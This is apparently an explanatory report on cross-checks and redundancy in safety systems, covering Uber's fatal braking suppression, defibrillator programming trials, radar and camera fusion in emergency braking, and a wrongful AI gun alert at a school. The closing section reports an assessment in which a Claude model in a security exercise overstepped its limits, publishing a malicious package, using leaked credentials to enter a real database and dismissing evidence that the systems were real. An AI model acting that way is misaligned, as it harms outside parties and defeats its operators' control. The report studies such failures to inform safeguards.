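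Removing the pause alone would not have saved the woman. Stopping in time required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s², and when the car could not stop within that limit, the software did not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber also limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash.

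The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done much better, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulation of 20 variations of the woman's path, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 cases, partly because the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and the impact speed was below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo, but a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

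Uber relied on the operator to brake when its software would not, but the car did not alert her until the suppression ended. She had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, and for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected that combining it with a design that would not brake just to reduce the severity of a crash removed layers of protection.

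After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in steps and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This suggests the suppression had prevented little of that braking, but the evidence is weak because by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. False emergencies may be more common at 45 mph, where the system has to react to objects further away.

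### Waiting before a shock

A large trial of heart devices had found the opposite, with fewer deaths when the devices waited longer and used higher thresholds. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat through a wire in the heart. If it detects a dangerously fast rhythm from the lower chambers, it delivers a burst of rapid pacing, which patients rarely feel, or a painful shock. Sometimes it treats a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers. Doctors call such a false intervention inappropriate therapy.

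Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups with different ICD settings. The trial, MADIT-RIT, enrolled people at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm who had not yet had one. The hazard ratios in the table compare each group's risk over time with that of the conventional group, so a ratio of 0.45 means a 55 percent lower risk.

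| Group | When the device treated a fast rhythm | Hazard ratio for a first inappropriate therapy | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 s at 170–199 beats per minute; after 1 s at 200 or more | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | After 2.5 s at 200 or more | 0.21 | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) |
| Delayed | After 60 s at 170–199; after 12 s at 200–249; after 2.5 s at 250 or more | 0.24 | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

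There is little doubt that inappropriate therapy fell substantially, but the effect on deaths is less certain. Only 71 patients died during an average follow-up of 1.4 years, and the confidence interval for the delayed group just includes no effect. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the results hypothesis-generating. It also noted that the devices delivered fewer appropriate therapies without an increase in adverse outcomes, which suggests that many of the slower rhythms would have stopped on their own.

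Nobody has fully explained why fewer patients died, but unnecessary therapy may do direct harm. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) analysed the 71 deaths and found that patients who had received inappropriate therapy had 2.6 times the risk of dying. The risk was 6.3 times as high for those who had received appropriate shocks, but patients whose devices had correctly used pacing alone had no extra risk. After allowing for the therapies each patient received, the risk was still twice as high with the conventional settings as with the high-rate settings, so the therapies may not account for the whole difference.

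A sicker heart can also cause both the shocks and the death. *Survival After Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (Aktaş, Younis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 5,516 patients from five trials, including MADIT-RIT, to separate the effect of the shocks from that of the underlying disease. Appropriate shocks and treatment for very fast rhythms were associated with higher later mortality than inappropriate shocks were, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Survival After ICD Shocks* (2021). This suggests that the underlying disease is the main reason shocked patients die more often. The MADIT-RIT result still holds, because random assignment should have spread the sicker patients evenly across the groups, but the finding weakens the simplest explanation of how the new settings saved lives, which is that they spared patients harmful shocks.

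Other studies support longer waits. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of wearable defibrillators, describes PREPARE, an earlier study in which slower detection and less aggressive settings cut the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17 to 9 percent. Fainting from arrhythmia did not increase. Another review, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, lists three randomised trials that favour longer detection and cites pooled analyses that found lower mortality without more fainting. Together, these findings are good evidence that the older devices intervened too readily.

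Waiting helped these patients because a fast rhythm may end within seconds, so the delay showed whether they still needed treatment. Even ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, usually leaves minutes in which a shock can save the patient, so a few more seconds take little of the available time. At Tempe, the pause took five-sixths of the available time, and waiting was unlikely to remove the hazard of a pedestrian 22 metres ahead.

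The delayed group's settings also shortened the wait as the danger grew, from 60 seconds for the slowest rhythms to 2.5 for the fastest. Uber's pause, by contrast, applied only in emergencies, when gentle braking was no longer enough and the car had the least time to spare.

### The misses that nobody counts

In an editorial published with MADIT-RIT, Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" (quoted in Stuart, *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*). He expected this to leave some important arrhythmias undetected but to improve survival overall.

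*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients at four institutions whose implanted defibrillators were working but failed to treat fibrillation in time. Five died, four needed shocks from an external defibrillator, and a late shock from the implanted device saved one. In nine of the ten, the rhythm never met the programmed criteria. For seven of those nine, the thresholds followed general recommendations, but no published trial had tested them on that manufacturer's devices.

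This case series shows how a good setting can fail when copied to another product, though it cannot show how common such failures are. Devices differ in how they filter the signal and in their criteria for the end of an episode, so a threshold that works with one manufacturer's detection logic may cause another manufacturer's device to withhold a shock.

Missed interventions are also harder to count than false ones. A patient who receives a needless shock will usually report it, but if a device fails to treat a fatal rhythm, the patient dies, and often nobody reads the device's memory. Monkhouse and colleagues point out in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* that most studies of detection software use recordings from patients who survived, which leaves out the worst failures.

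Their own clinic, at Barts Heart Centre in London, had reviewed 849 patients over about 20 months and found no undetected arrhythmias. It kept similar settings for its more than 4,000 patients and later came across six who had died without the shocks they needed. The review could not have ruled this out, because finding no failures among 849 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.35 percent, and six in 4,000 is 0.15 percent.

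In an earlier defibrillator trial with 1,820 patients, researchers read the devices of 24 people who had died suddenly. Four devices had failed to give a shock, and in two others the device's own pacing had set off the fatal rhythm. American reports of untreated arrhythmias rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023. Monkhouse and colleagues suspect that the stricter settings may have contributed, but they acknowledge that the data are sparse and biased, since doctors tend to read a device only after a suspicious death. They want clinics to read every device within 24 to 48 hours of a patient's death, before newer recordings overwrite the fatal episode.

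## Radar and camera in automatic emergency braking

Sensors of the same kind can fail together, as the frozen vanes near Pamplona did. Carmakers can reduce this risk by using two kinds of sensor, and many use a radar and a camera for automatic emergency braking (AEB). These have few faults in common, but they disagree much more often than two vanes do, so the designer has to decide what the car does when that happens.

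### What each sensor measures

A car radar measures the distance to an object directly, by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. It also uses the shift in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the object is approaching. Darkness and glare don't affect it, and fog has little effect.

Radar measures direction, especially height, much less accurately than distance or speed. An overhead sign 6 metres up and 100 metres ahead is only about 3 degrees above a radar in the car's grille, and the car approaches it at the same speed as it would a stopped vehicle. Many car radars cannot distinguish the sign from a stopped vehicle at that range. Echo strength is not a reliable way to identify an obstacle, because metal reflects radio waves very well. A steel plate over a trench, or even a drinks can, may return a stronger echo than a pedestrian. For years, many carmakers programmed the software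 to ignore most echoes from stationary objects at high speed. This prevented false braking for signs and bridges, but it also meant the software could ignore stopped vehicles.

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. Its software can recognise a pedestrian or a lorry and place it accurately to the left or right, but a single camera does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it, for example from how large an object appears. If it assumes that a car is 1.8 metres wide and the car is really 1.5, it will place a car 30 metres away at 36 metres. The growth of the image is more useful because it indicates the time to collision whatever the object's size. An object whose image grows by 5 percent in a tenth of a second is about two seconds away at the current speed. This makes it possible to do emergency braking with a camera alone.

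Camera software can mistake a shadow across the road for an obstacle, or miss an object unlike any in its training data. Low sun, fog, dust or darkness can also hide an obstacle from the camera.

### Fewer shared faults, more disagreement

A steel plate that triggers one radar would also trigger a second radar of the same type, but a camera can show that the plate is flat. Radar can likewise correct a camera that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, because a shadow returns no echo. Adding a camera to a radar therefore prevents many false alarms that a second radar would repeat.

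A radar and a camera can disagree while both are working normally, as when the radar detects a car in fog and the camera does not. A 20-degree difference between two angle-of-attack vanes, however, means at least one is faulty. Boeing can switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight when the vanes disagree, but if a carmaker applied the same rule to automatic emergency braking (AEB), a fog bank or overhead sign would disable it for the rest of the drive.

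Before software can tell whether a radar and a camera disagree, it must decide which radar echo belongs to which object in the image. This takes some work because the sensors measure at different moments and place objects with different errors. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) aligned radar and camera recordings from Volvo city buses in time, then matched radar targets to camera targets that lay close enough together. Some targets had no match in the other sensor's data. A matching error can make one real car look like two doubtful objects, each detected by only one sensor.

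### Requiring both sensors

*Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection* (Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson, 2010) describes an early system for pedestrians, sold by Volvo at the time, that braked automatically only after both radar and camera confirmed an object. According to Volvo Cars, the radar detected objects and measured their distance, and the camera identified them. When both sensors agreed, Volvo was confident enough to let the car brake at full power. Coelingh and his colleagues found that the system could avoid collisions at speeds up to 35 km/h and reduce the impact speed by up to 35 km/h at higher speeds.

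The whole system then has the camera's limits. *Collision warning*, a page of Volvo Cars' owner's manual, warns that the system can detect only pedestrians who are standing upright and must identify their head, arms, shoulders and legs. If a parked car hides someone's legs from the camera, the system does not detect them, even if the radar receives a clear echo.

### Braking on one sensor

A rule that lets either sensor trigger the brakes avoids such misses, but the car then brakes for both sensors' false alarms. Tesla moved partly towards this rule in 2016, after a fatal crash in Florida. A Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla said that Autopilot had not detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Elon Musk, its chief executive, added that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign"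 to avoid false braking. The high side of a trailer can look like a sign to a radar, so the filter had probably removed a true echo when the camera also failed.

That September, Tesla announced in a blog post, *Upgrading Autopilot: Seeing the World in Radar*, that the radar would be able to trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. To reduce false alarms, the software would combine radar snapshots taken every tenth of a second into a fuller picture. Tesla's cars would also record where the radar alone would have braked for a sign or bridge. If several cars passed such an object safely, Tesla would add its location to a list of echoes that the cars could ignore.

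The list is a plausibility check based on data from other cars, and it should work well for bridges because they don't move. But it could suppress a true alarm if a lorry stopped directly under a listed bridge.

### Braking harder as certainty grows

Tesla planned for the car to brake only mildly at first if the radar detected an obstacle and the camera did not, then to increase the force, reaching full strength at about 99.99 percent certainty of a collision. In a simpler version, the car brakes gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and fully when both do.

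Braking gently while waiting for a second sensor to confirm a danger does little harm if the alarm is false and starts slowing the car sooner if it is true. But if the second sensor never confirms the danger, for example because the fog is too thick for the camera, gentle braking will usually only make the collision less severe. Frequent mild braking may also annoy drivers enough that they switch the system off.

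Volvo's system also acted in stages, depending on how imminent the collision was. Volvo Cars describes a warning light and sound first, then slight braking. A designer can combine this approach with Tesla's plan, in which the braking force depended on how certain the system was that an obstacle existed.

The table shows what each rule does in three situations. It assumes that the radar software has not filtered out the stopped car.

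| Rule | Steel plate, radar alarm only | Shadow, camera alarm only | Stopped car in thick fog, radar alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must confirm | No braking | No braking | No braking |
| Either suffices | Full false braking | Full false braking | Full braking |
| Gentle on one, full on both | Gentle false braking | Gentle false braking | Gentle braking, softer collision |

### Processing the raw data together

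These rules combine decisions that each sensor's software has already made. In early fusion, a computer instead processes the raw radar and camera data together, so weak evidence from one sensor can support weak evidence from the other.

Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is ahead start at 1 to 1,000, and the car should brake when they are better than even. A dim shape in the camera image multiplies the odds by 50, and so does a faint radar echo from the same place. Each alone raises the odds only to 1 to 20, so separate camera and radar detectors would both report nothing. If the two signals are independent, together they raise the odds to 2.5 to 1, and the car brakes. Separate detectors could provide much of this benefit by passing on probabilities instead of a yes or no, though they would lose detail that a joint system could use.

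Joint processing makes faults harder to contain. Engineers can test separate detectors individually and compare their outputs on the road. A single neural network that takes in both signals has only one output, and corrupted radar data can interfere with its use of a good camera image. The network may also learn to rely almost entirely on whichever sensor was better in training, and engineers may not notice until that sensor fails.

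### Mobileye's three subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, prefers to process data from different types of sensors separately. In 2024 it published a scheme for combining the outputs of three subsystems, which use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, the car can follow the majority of the subsystems.

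On other questions, the subsystems may not produce a majority answer. For example, three subsystems can place the edge of a lane in three different positions, and the median will not always give a sensible path. For these cases, Mobileye gives each subsystem a role. The primary proposes an answer and the guardian checks whether it is acceptable. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer.

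Like a 2-out-of-3 vote, this scheme can produce a wrong result only if at least two subsystems err at once. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer and the car uses the fallback's correct one. If only the guardian errs, by rejecting a correct answer from the primary, the car uses the fallback's answer, which is also correct. If only the fallback is wrong, the guardian accepts the primary's answer and the car does not use the fallback's.

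Two subsystems can still be wrong at the same time, for example when heavy snow impairs both cameras and lidar. The scheme also needs a third subsystem, which most cars with AEB lack.

### Tesla's removal of radar

In mid-2021 Tesla began building cars without radar, and it later switched the radar off in many older ones. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. Musk also argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. In August 2025 he wrote that lidar and radar make a car less safe, asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

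A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two sensors. Suppose the camera is wrong about an obstacle once in 10,000 decisions and the radar once in 100. If their errors are independent, the radar is wrong in about 99 of every 100 disagreements. A car that follows the radar in these cases will brake for many obstacles that do not exist, while a car that always follows the camera gains nothing from having a radar. Under these assumptions, the radar becomes steadily less useful as cameras improve.

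Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision team until 2022, has made the more practical argument that every added sensor needs its own suppliers, calibration, software and training data, and takes engineers' time away from the cameras. This is probably the stronger case for Tesla's decision to drop radar, because it holds even if radar would improve safety slightly.

Waymo's sixth-generation driverless taxi system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars with overlapping fields of view. Waymo argues that each kind of sensor covers conditions in which another is weak, so the car can continue safely when one of them degrades. A driverless taxi needs this more than a car with ordinary AEB does, because the taxi has no driver to take over.

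The main engineering reply to Musk is that removing a sensor prevents disagreement between sensors but doesn't correct the remaining sensor's errors. If the camera misses a car and there is no radar to contradict it, the system drives on. Jalopnik also argues, about the comparison with human eyes, that a carmaker that can give a car better perception than a person has little reason not to.

The reply is strongest when the sensors' reliability changes with the weather. Suppose that in fog the camera is wrong one time in five, while the radar is still wrong once in 100. The camera is now at fault in about 96 percent of disagreements. The system should therefore prefer the camera in clear weather and the radar in fog, so a fixed preference for either will sometimes be wrong. Weighting the sensors by their current reliability can do better than either fixed preference, but only if the system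 detects that the camera's view has deteriorated. Otherwise it will rely on the camera at the wrong time, and the ambiguity Musk worries about will be a real problem.

In principle, disagreement between sensors need not reduce safety, contrary to Musk's claim. A second sensor cannot make a well-designed decision worse on average, because the system can always give it little weight. Tesla's old radar, combined with its 2021 software, could have made the cars better or worse, and which it did is an empirical question.

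### The unexpected-braking probe

In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, according to Teslarati. Many of the cars were built without radar, and critics attributed the complaints to its removal.

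NHTSA closed the probe in the summer of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives about 300 original complaints, followed by 45 incident reports for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking. NHTSA also judged the hazard low, because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the car behind to come dangerously close.

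Complaints about phantom braking almost disappeared even though Tesla did not put the radar back. This is good evidence against the claim that a camera-only car must have frequent phantom braking, but the complaint counts are weak evidence on whether radar would have made the cars safer.

Most owners do not complain to a regulator. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the document that closed the probe, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla's records, or about 22 reports for every complaint. The official count could therefore change a great deal if owners became more or less willing to complain. News coverage encourages complaints, and owners may stop reporting a fault once they are used to it or have sold the car.

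If the yearly figures and the total use the same definition, about 760 of the 1,182 complaints were made between the opening of the probe and the end of 2023. Either the early 2022 updates did not solve the problem immediately, or publicity brought in many reports of older incidents.

More importantly, the complaints cover only false interventions. Tesla could have reduced these by allowing more missed interventions, which are as hard to count in cars as in defibrillators because the driver may not know after a crash that the car should have braked. Radar's main advantage should be in preventing missed interventions.

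A proper test would compare similar cars with and without radar over the same period, and count how often per mile each group failed to brake when needed or braked when not needed. Tesla may be able to do this, since it built the same models both ways in 2021. Standard tests provide some indirect evidence. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, gave the camera-only Model Y 98 percent for its safety-assistance systems in 2022, so cameras alone can perform very well on a test track, where there is no thick fog or low sun.

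### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA has a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD) crashes in such conditions. FSD is software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It is a different function from AEB but depends on the same cameras.

When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver, which is a plausibility check on the whole camera system. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD) crashes in reduced visibility in October 2024, after four crashes, and eventually identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes it reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.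 Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also announced a method of processing the cameras' raw light measurements, which it calls direct photon counting and says eliminates the problem with glare.

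In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative stage. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents. On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. It also asked for any tests in poor visibility before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions of the system.

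These crashes are stronger evidence against Tesla's position than the complaints are for it, because radar detects vehicles ahead well and glare and dust barely affect it. The evidence is still limited, since nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a rate, and cars with radar also crash in fog. NHTSA suspects that the true number is higher, because gaps in Tesla's data made it difficult to identify every crash with FSD in use.

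The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time, so Tesla could perhaps correct it without radar. Software that recognised glare reliably could slow the car or return control to the driver earlier. This would reduce crashes but make the system available less often, much as switching off MCAS does.

### False braking in cars with both sensors

Other carmakers kept radar and still have phantom braking. *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) reports that NHTSA had opened 12 investigations into AEB since 2014, with seven still open in August 2024, and had issued 28 recalls involving forward collision avoidance. One open investigation covered about 3 million Hondas, with 50 reported injuries. Honda's system on these models uses both radar and a camera.

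The buses that Gong and Wang studied also have both radar and cameras. They classed 63 of 123 automatic braking events as false. An event counted as false if the predicted time to a collision was above a threshold, which rose from 1.4 seconds at low speeds to about 2 seconds, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds.

The second criterion is doubtful, since emergency braking exists for drivers who do not react. It was the only reason for classing 21 of the events as false. The other 42, about a third of all events, met the time criterion, and 21 of those met both criteria. Even the lowest count, 21 out of 123, is a large share for a system with two kinds of sensor. But real emergencies are rare, so a high share of false events does not by itself mean the system is badly designed.

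False braking depends on the fusion rule and on how the software predicts movement, as well as on the sensors, so adding a second kind of sensor may not eliminate it. For example, a car brakes falsely if the radar and camera both correctly detect a pedestrian at the kerb but the software wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will step into the road.

### The American standard

The number of cars with AEB is no longer the main issue in the United States. In December 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced that 20 carmakers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). But the pledge was for low-speed braking, and Boigon notes that the government's tests went no higher than 25 mph, although most crashes that cause deaths,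 injuries or damage happen at higher speeds.

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to set a minimum performance standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023) proposed one with about four years to comply, and the final version of May 2024, known as FMVSS 127, allowed about five, until September 2029. It sets these requirements:

- **Vehicles ahead:** AEB must work at speeds from about 6 to 90 mph, and in tests at up to 62 mph the car must not touch the vehicle in front.
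- **Pedestrians:** AEB must work at up to about 45 mph. The tests include a pedestrian who appears suddenly, and some take place in the dark.
- **False activation:** The car must drive over a steel trench plate, and between two parked cars, without braking significantly.

Carmakers can choose their own sensors. The steel plate test checks for a typical radar error. The test of driving between parked cars checks whether the system can tell that the vehicles on each side are outside the car's path, which is hard for a radar that measures direction poorly. A car that brakes only when its radar and camera agree should pass both tests fairly easily. But the same rule makes the car depend on its camera in the dark, when the camera works least well.

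### Would the standard cause more phantom braking?

Carmakers, including Honda, Nissan, Stellantis and Volkswagen, warned of problems with automatic emergency braking at higher speeds. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued in its petition that systems must predict collisions earlier at higher speeds, and that cars would brake when the drivers behind did not expect it, causing new rear-end collisions. Boigon reports that Honda and Bosch were concerned that current sensors cannot identify objects far enough away to avoid all contact without false alarms.

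The physics supports the first part of this argument. The table gives the shortest distance from a stationary obstacle at which a car can start braking at 8 m/s² and still stop before hitting it, along with the corresponding time before the predicted impact.

| Speed | Distance | Time before predicted impact |
|---|---|---|
| 22 mph (35 km/h), the limit for Volvo's 2010 system | 6 m | 0.6 s |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 25 m | 1.3 s |
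| 62 mph (100 km/h) | 48 m | 1.7 s |

At 22 mph, the system can wait until 0.6 seconds before a collision to brake, when a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second is 0.9 metres from the car's path. At 45 mph, it has to brake 1.3 seconds before, when the pedestrian is still 1.9 metres from the path and may yet stop at the kerb. A better sensor can locate the pedestrian more accurately, but it can't show whether they will stop.

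It is less clear how much harm the extra false braking would do. In the Tesla probe, NHTSA recorded about 25,900 incidents and no crashes, which suggests the crash rate was below about one in 8,600 reported incidents. The Honda injuries show other systems can do more damage, perhaps because they brake harder. Tesla's incidents also seem to have come mostly from driver-assistance features rather than full emergency stops, so they may understate the danger of a false stop at highway speed.

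A car that brakes falsely once in 10,000 miles would be a nuisance to many owners, yet it could easily pass both false-activation tests if something other than steel plates and parked cars triggers the braking. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, considers the tests the best NHTSA can do for now, because nobody can know exactly when a new technology will fail until it is on the road. In November 2024, NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests for changes (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, 2024).

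### The proposed delay

*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a lawsuit and a freeze under the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether the standard would take effect. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers.

NHTSA based its two-year extension of the automatic emergency braking mandate on early tests of 2025 models. According to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, concluded that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

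The results are believable, since radar and camera detections are hardest to confirm against each other at high speed and in darkness. They are weaker evidence that carmakers could not meet the original date, because the 2025 models went on sale at least four years before it and a manufacturer has little reason to pay for better sensors long before the law requires them.

Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary. In the alliance's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), she points out that carmakers already had more than five years and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds it inconsistent that the government is speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

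The 90 percent figure does not answer NHTSA, because it counts the cars that have the systems, while the tests measure how well the systems work. The comparison with autonomous vehicles is also imperfect, as many of these carry lidar and other sensors that would add considerably to the price of an ordinary car. Her objection to the time allowed is stronger, given that almost three years remained.

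Boigon cites an NHTSA estimate that the standard would save 362 lives each year. If it would save that many once every car on the road met it, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths in total, because each stage of the improvement would arrive two years later. The real number should be lower, since some cars will meet the standard early, and any deaths from false braking would reduce it further.

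NHTSA has no good figure for that last effect. In the proposal, it asks carmakers and the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, and allows 60 days for comments. The proposal would also add a procedure to verify that AEB can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. Chase wants the agency to leave the performance requirements unchanged.

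## Cross-checks for actions that rest on an AI system's judgment

Vanes and radars measure physical quantities such as angle and distance, but an AI system can produce a judgment, such as whether a camera image shows a gun or whether a computer belongs to a training exercise. A detector's output may lead a service to block a reply or close an account, a school to call the police, or a company to halt a computing job. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by running commands and using websites, may also act on its own reading of the evidence.

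The tools for checking sensors have counterparts in both situations.

| Tool | A detector triggers a measure | An agent acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera with software that looks for guns | A statement in the instructions, or the output of a command |
| Comparator | A person or second model that reviews the alert | A fresh copy of the model that judges the same evidence without the history |
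| Voter | Several detectors or reviewers | Several models that judge a proposed action |
| Plausibility check | Whether the object keeps its shape from one video frame to the next | Whether the target is on a list of permitted machines |
| Safe state | No measure, or a paused job | Stop and report |

The safe state is the hardest of these to apply to AI systems. Pilots can still fly the aircraft when MCAS switches off, but either response to a doubtful gun alert carries risk. Doing nothing may leave an armed person in a school, and sending armed police may endanger an unarmed one. An AI agent usually has an easier option, which is to stop, but only if its operators have given it a working way to do so.

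### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating crisps with friends after football practice. Minutes after he put the empty packet in his pocket, police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the packet, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. Allen told a television station quoted by CNN that his first thought was "was I about to die?"

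The alarm came from Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school district's camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure, in which trained safety staff immediately review each alert, validate or cancel it, and notify the police only if they validate it. This is a 2-out-of-2 rule, with the software as one channel and the reviewers as the other.

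Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a state school-safety official who worked with the county police had reviewed it and correctly cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

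The principal did not know about the cancellation. The district also sent alerts and cancellations to other staff "for awareness purposes", and the principal had received this alert as a text message. The Banner reported the explanation from Maryland's inspector general for education: the principal had followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, and a person who zooms in like this on a phone can overlook a new text. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

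The cross-check worked, but its result did not control the action, much as the AOA DISAGREE alert on the 737 MAX had no connection to MCAS. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Any one of them could start a police response and so, in practice, override the reviewers. Suppose twelve people besides the reviewers receive each alert, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of acting on one the reviewers have cancelled. The chance that at least one acts is then 1 − 0.99¹², about 11 percent.

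The image software had flagged only an unconfirmed match, but officers also responded without that uncertainty, to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so an unreviewed alert was very weak evidence of a gun. If the officers had known that, they might have approached the student differently.

The principal's decision had some merit. Someone who sees what may be a gun and cannot reach the safety office has good reason to call the police, because people could die during a delay. A better design would spare the principal that choice, such as by holding back the awareness messages until the reviewers had decided, or by showing the cancellation on the video page. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having them all use the Omnilert app. The district agreed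 to adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and police. Changing who receives an alert is probably more reliable than retraining, which still depends on a worried person noticing a text message.

### Agents that discounted the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not list which machines belonged to the exercise.

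The statement about internet access was like the radio altimeter's reading of minus 8 feet near Amsterdam. Both were wrong, and both came through a trusted channel with no warning. Unlike the autothrottle, the models then received a lot of evidence that the statement was false.

The incident that concerned Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and wait for the exercise's target to install it. To register an account, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to enter its owner's live database.

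The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. At one point it noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the output of each command without the rest of the history. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly done so for only three outputs, about 1 percent. The copies were identical to the original, so the difference must have come from what the original had already read and done.

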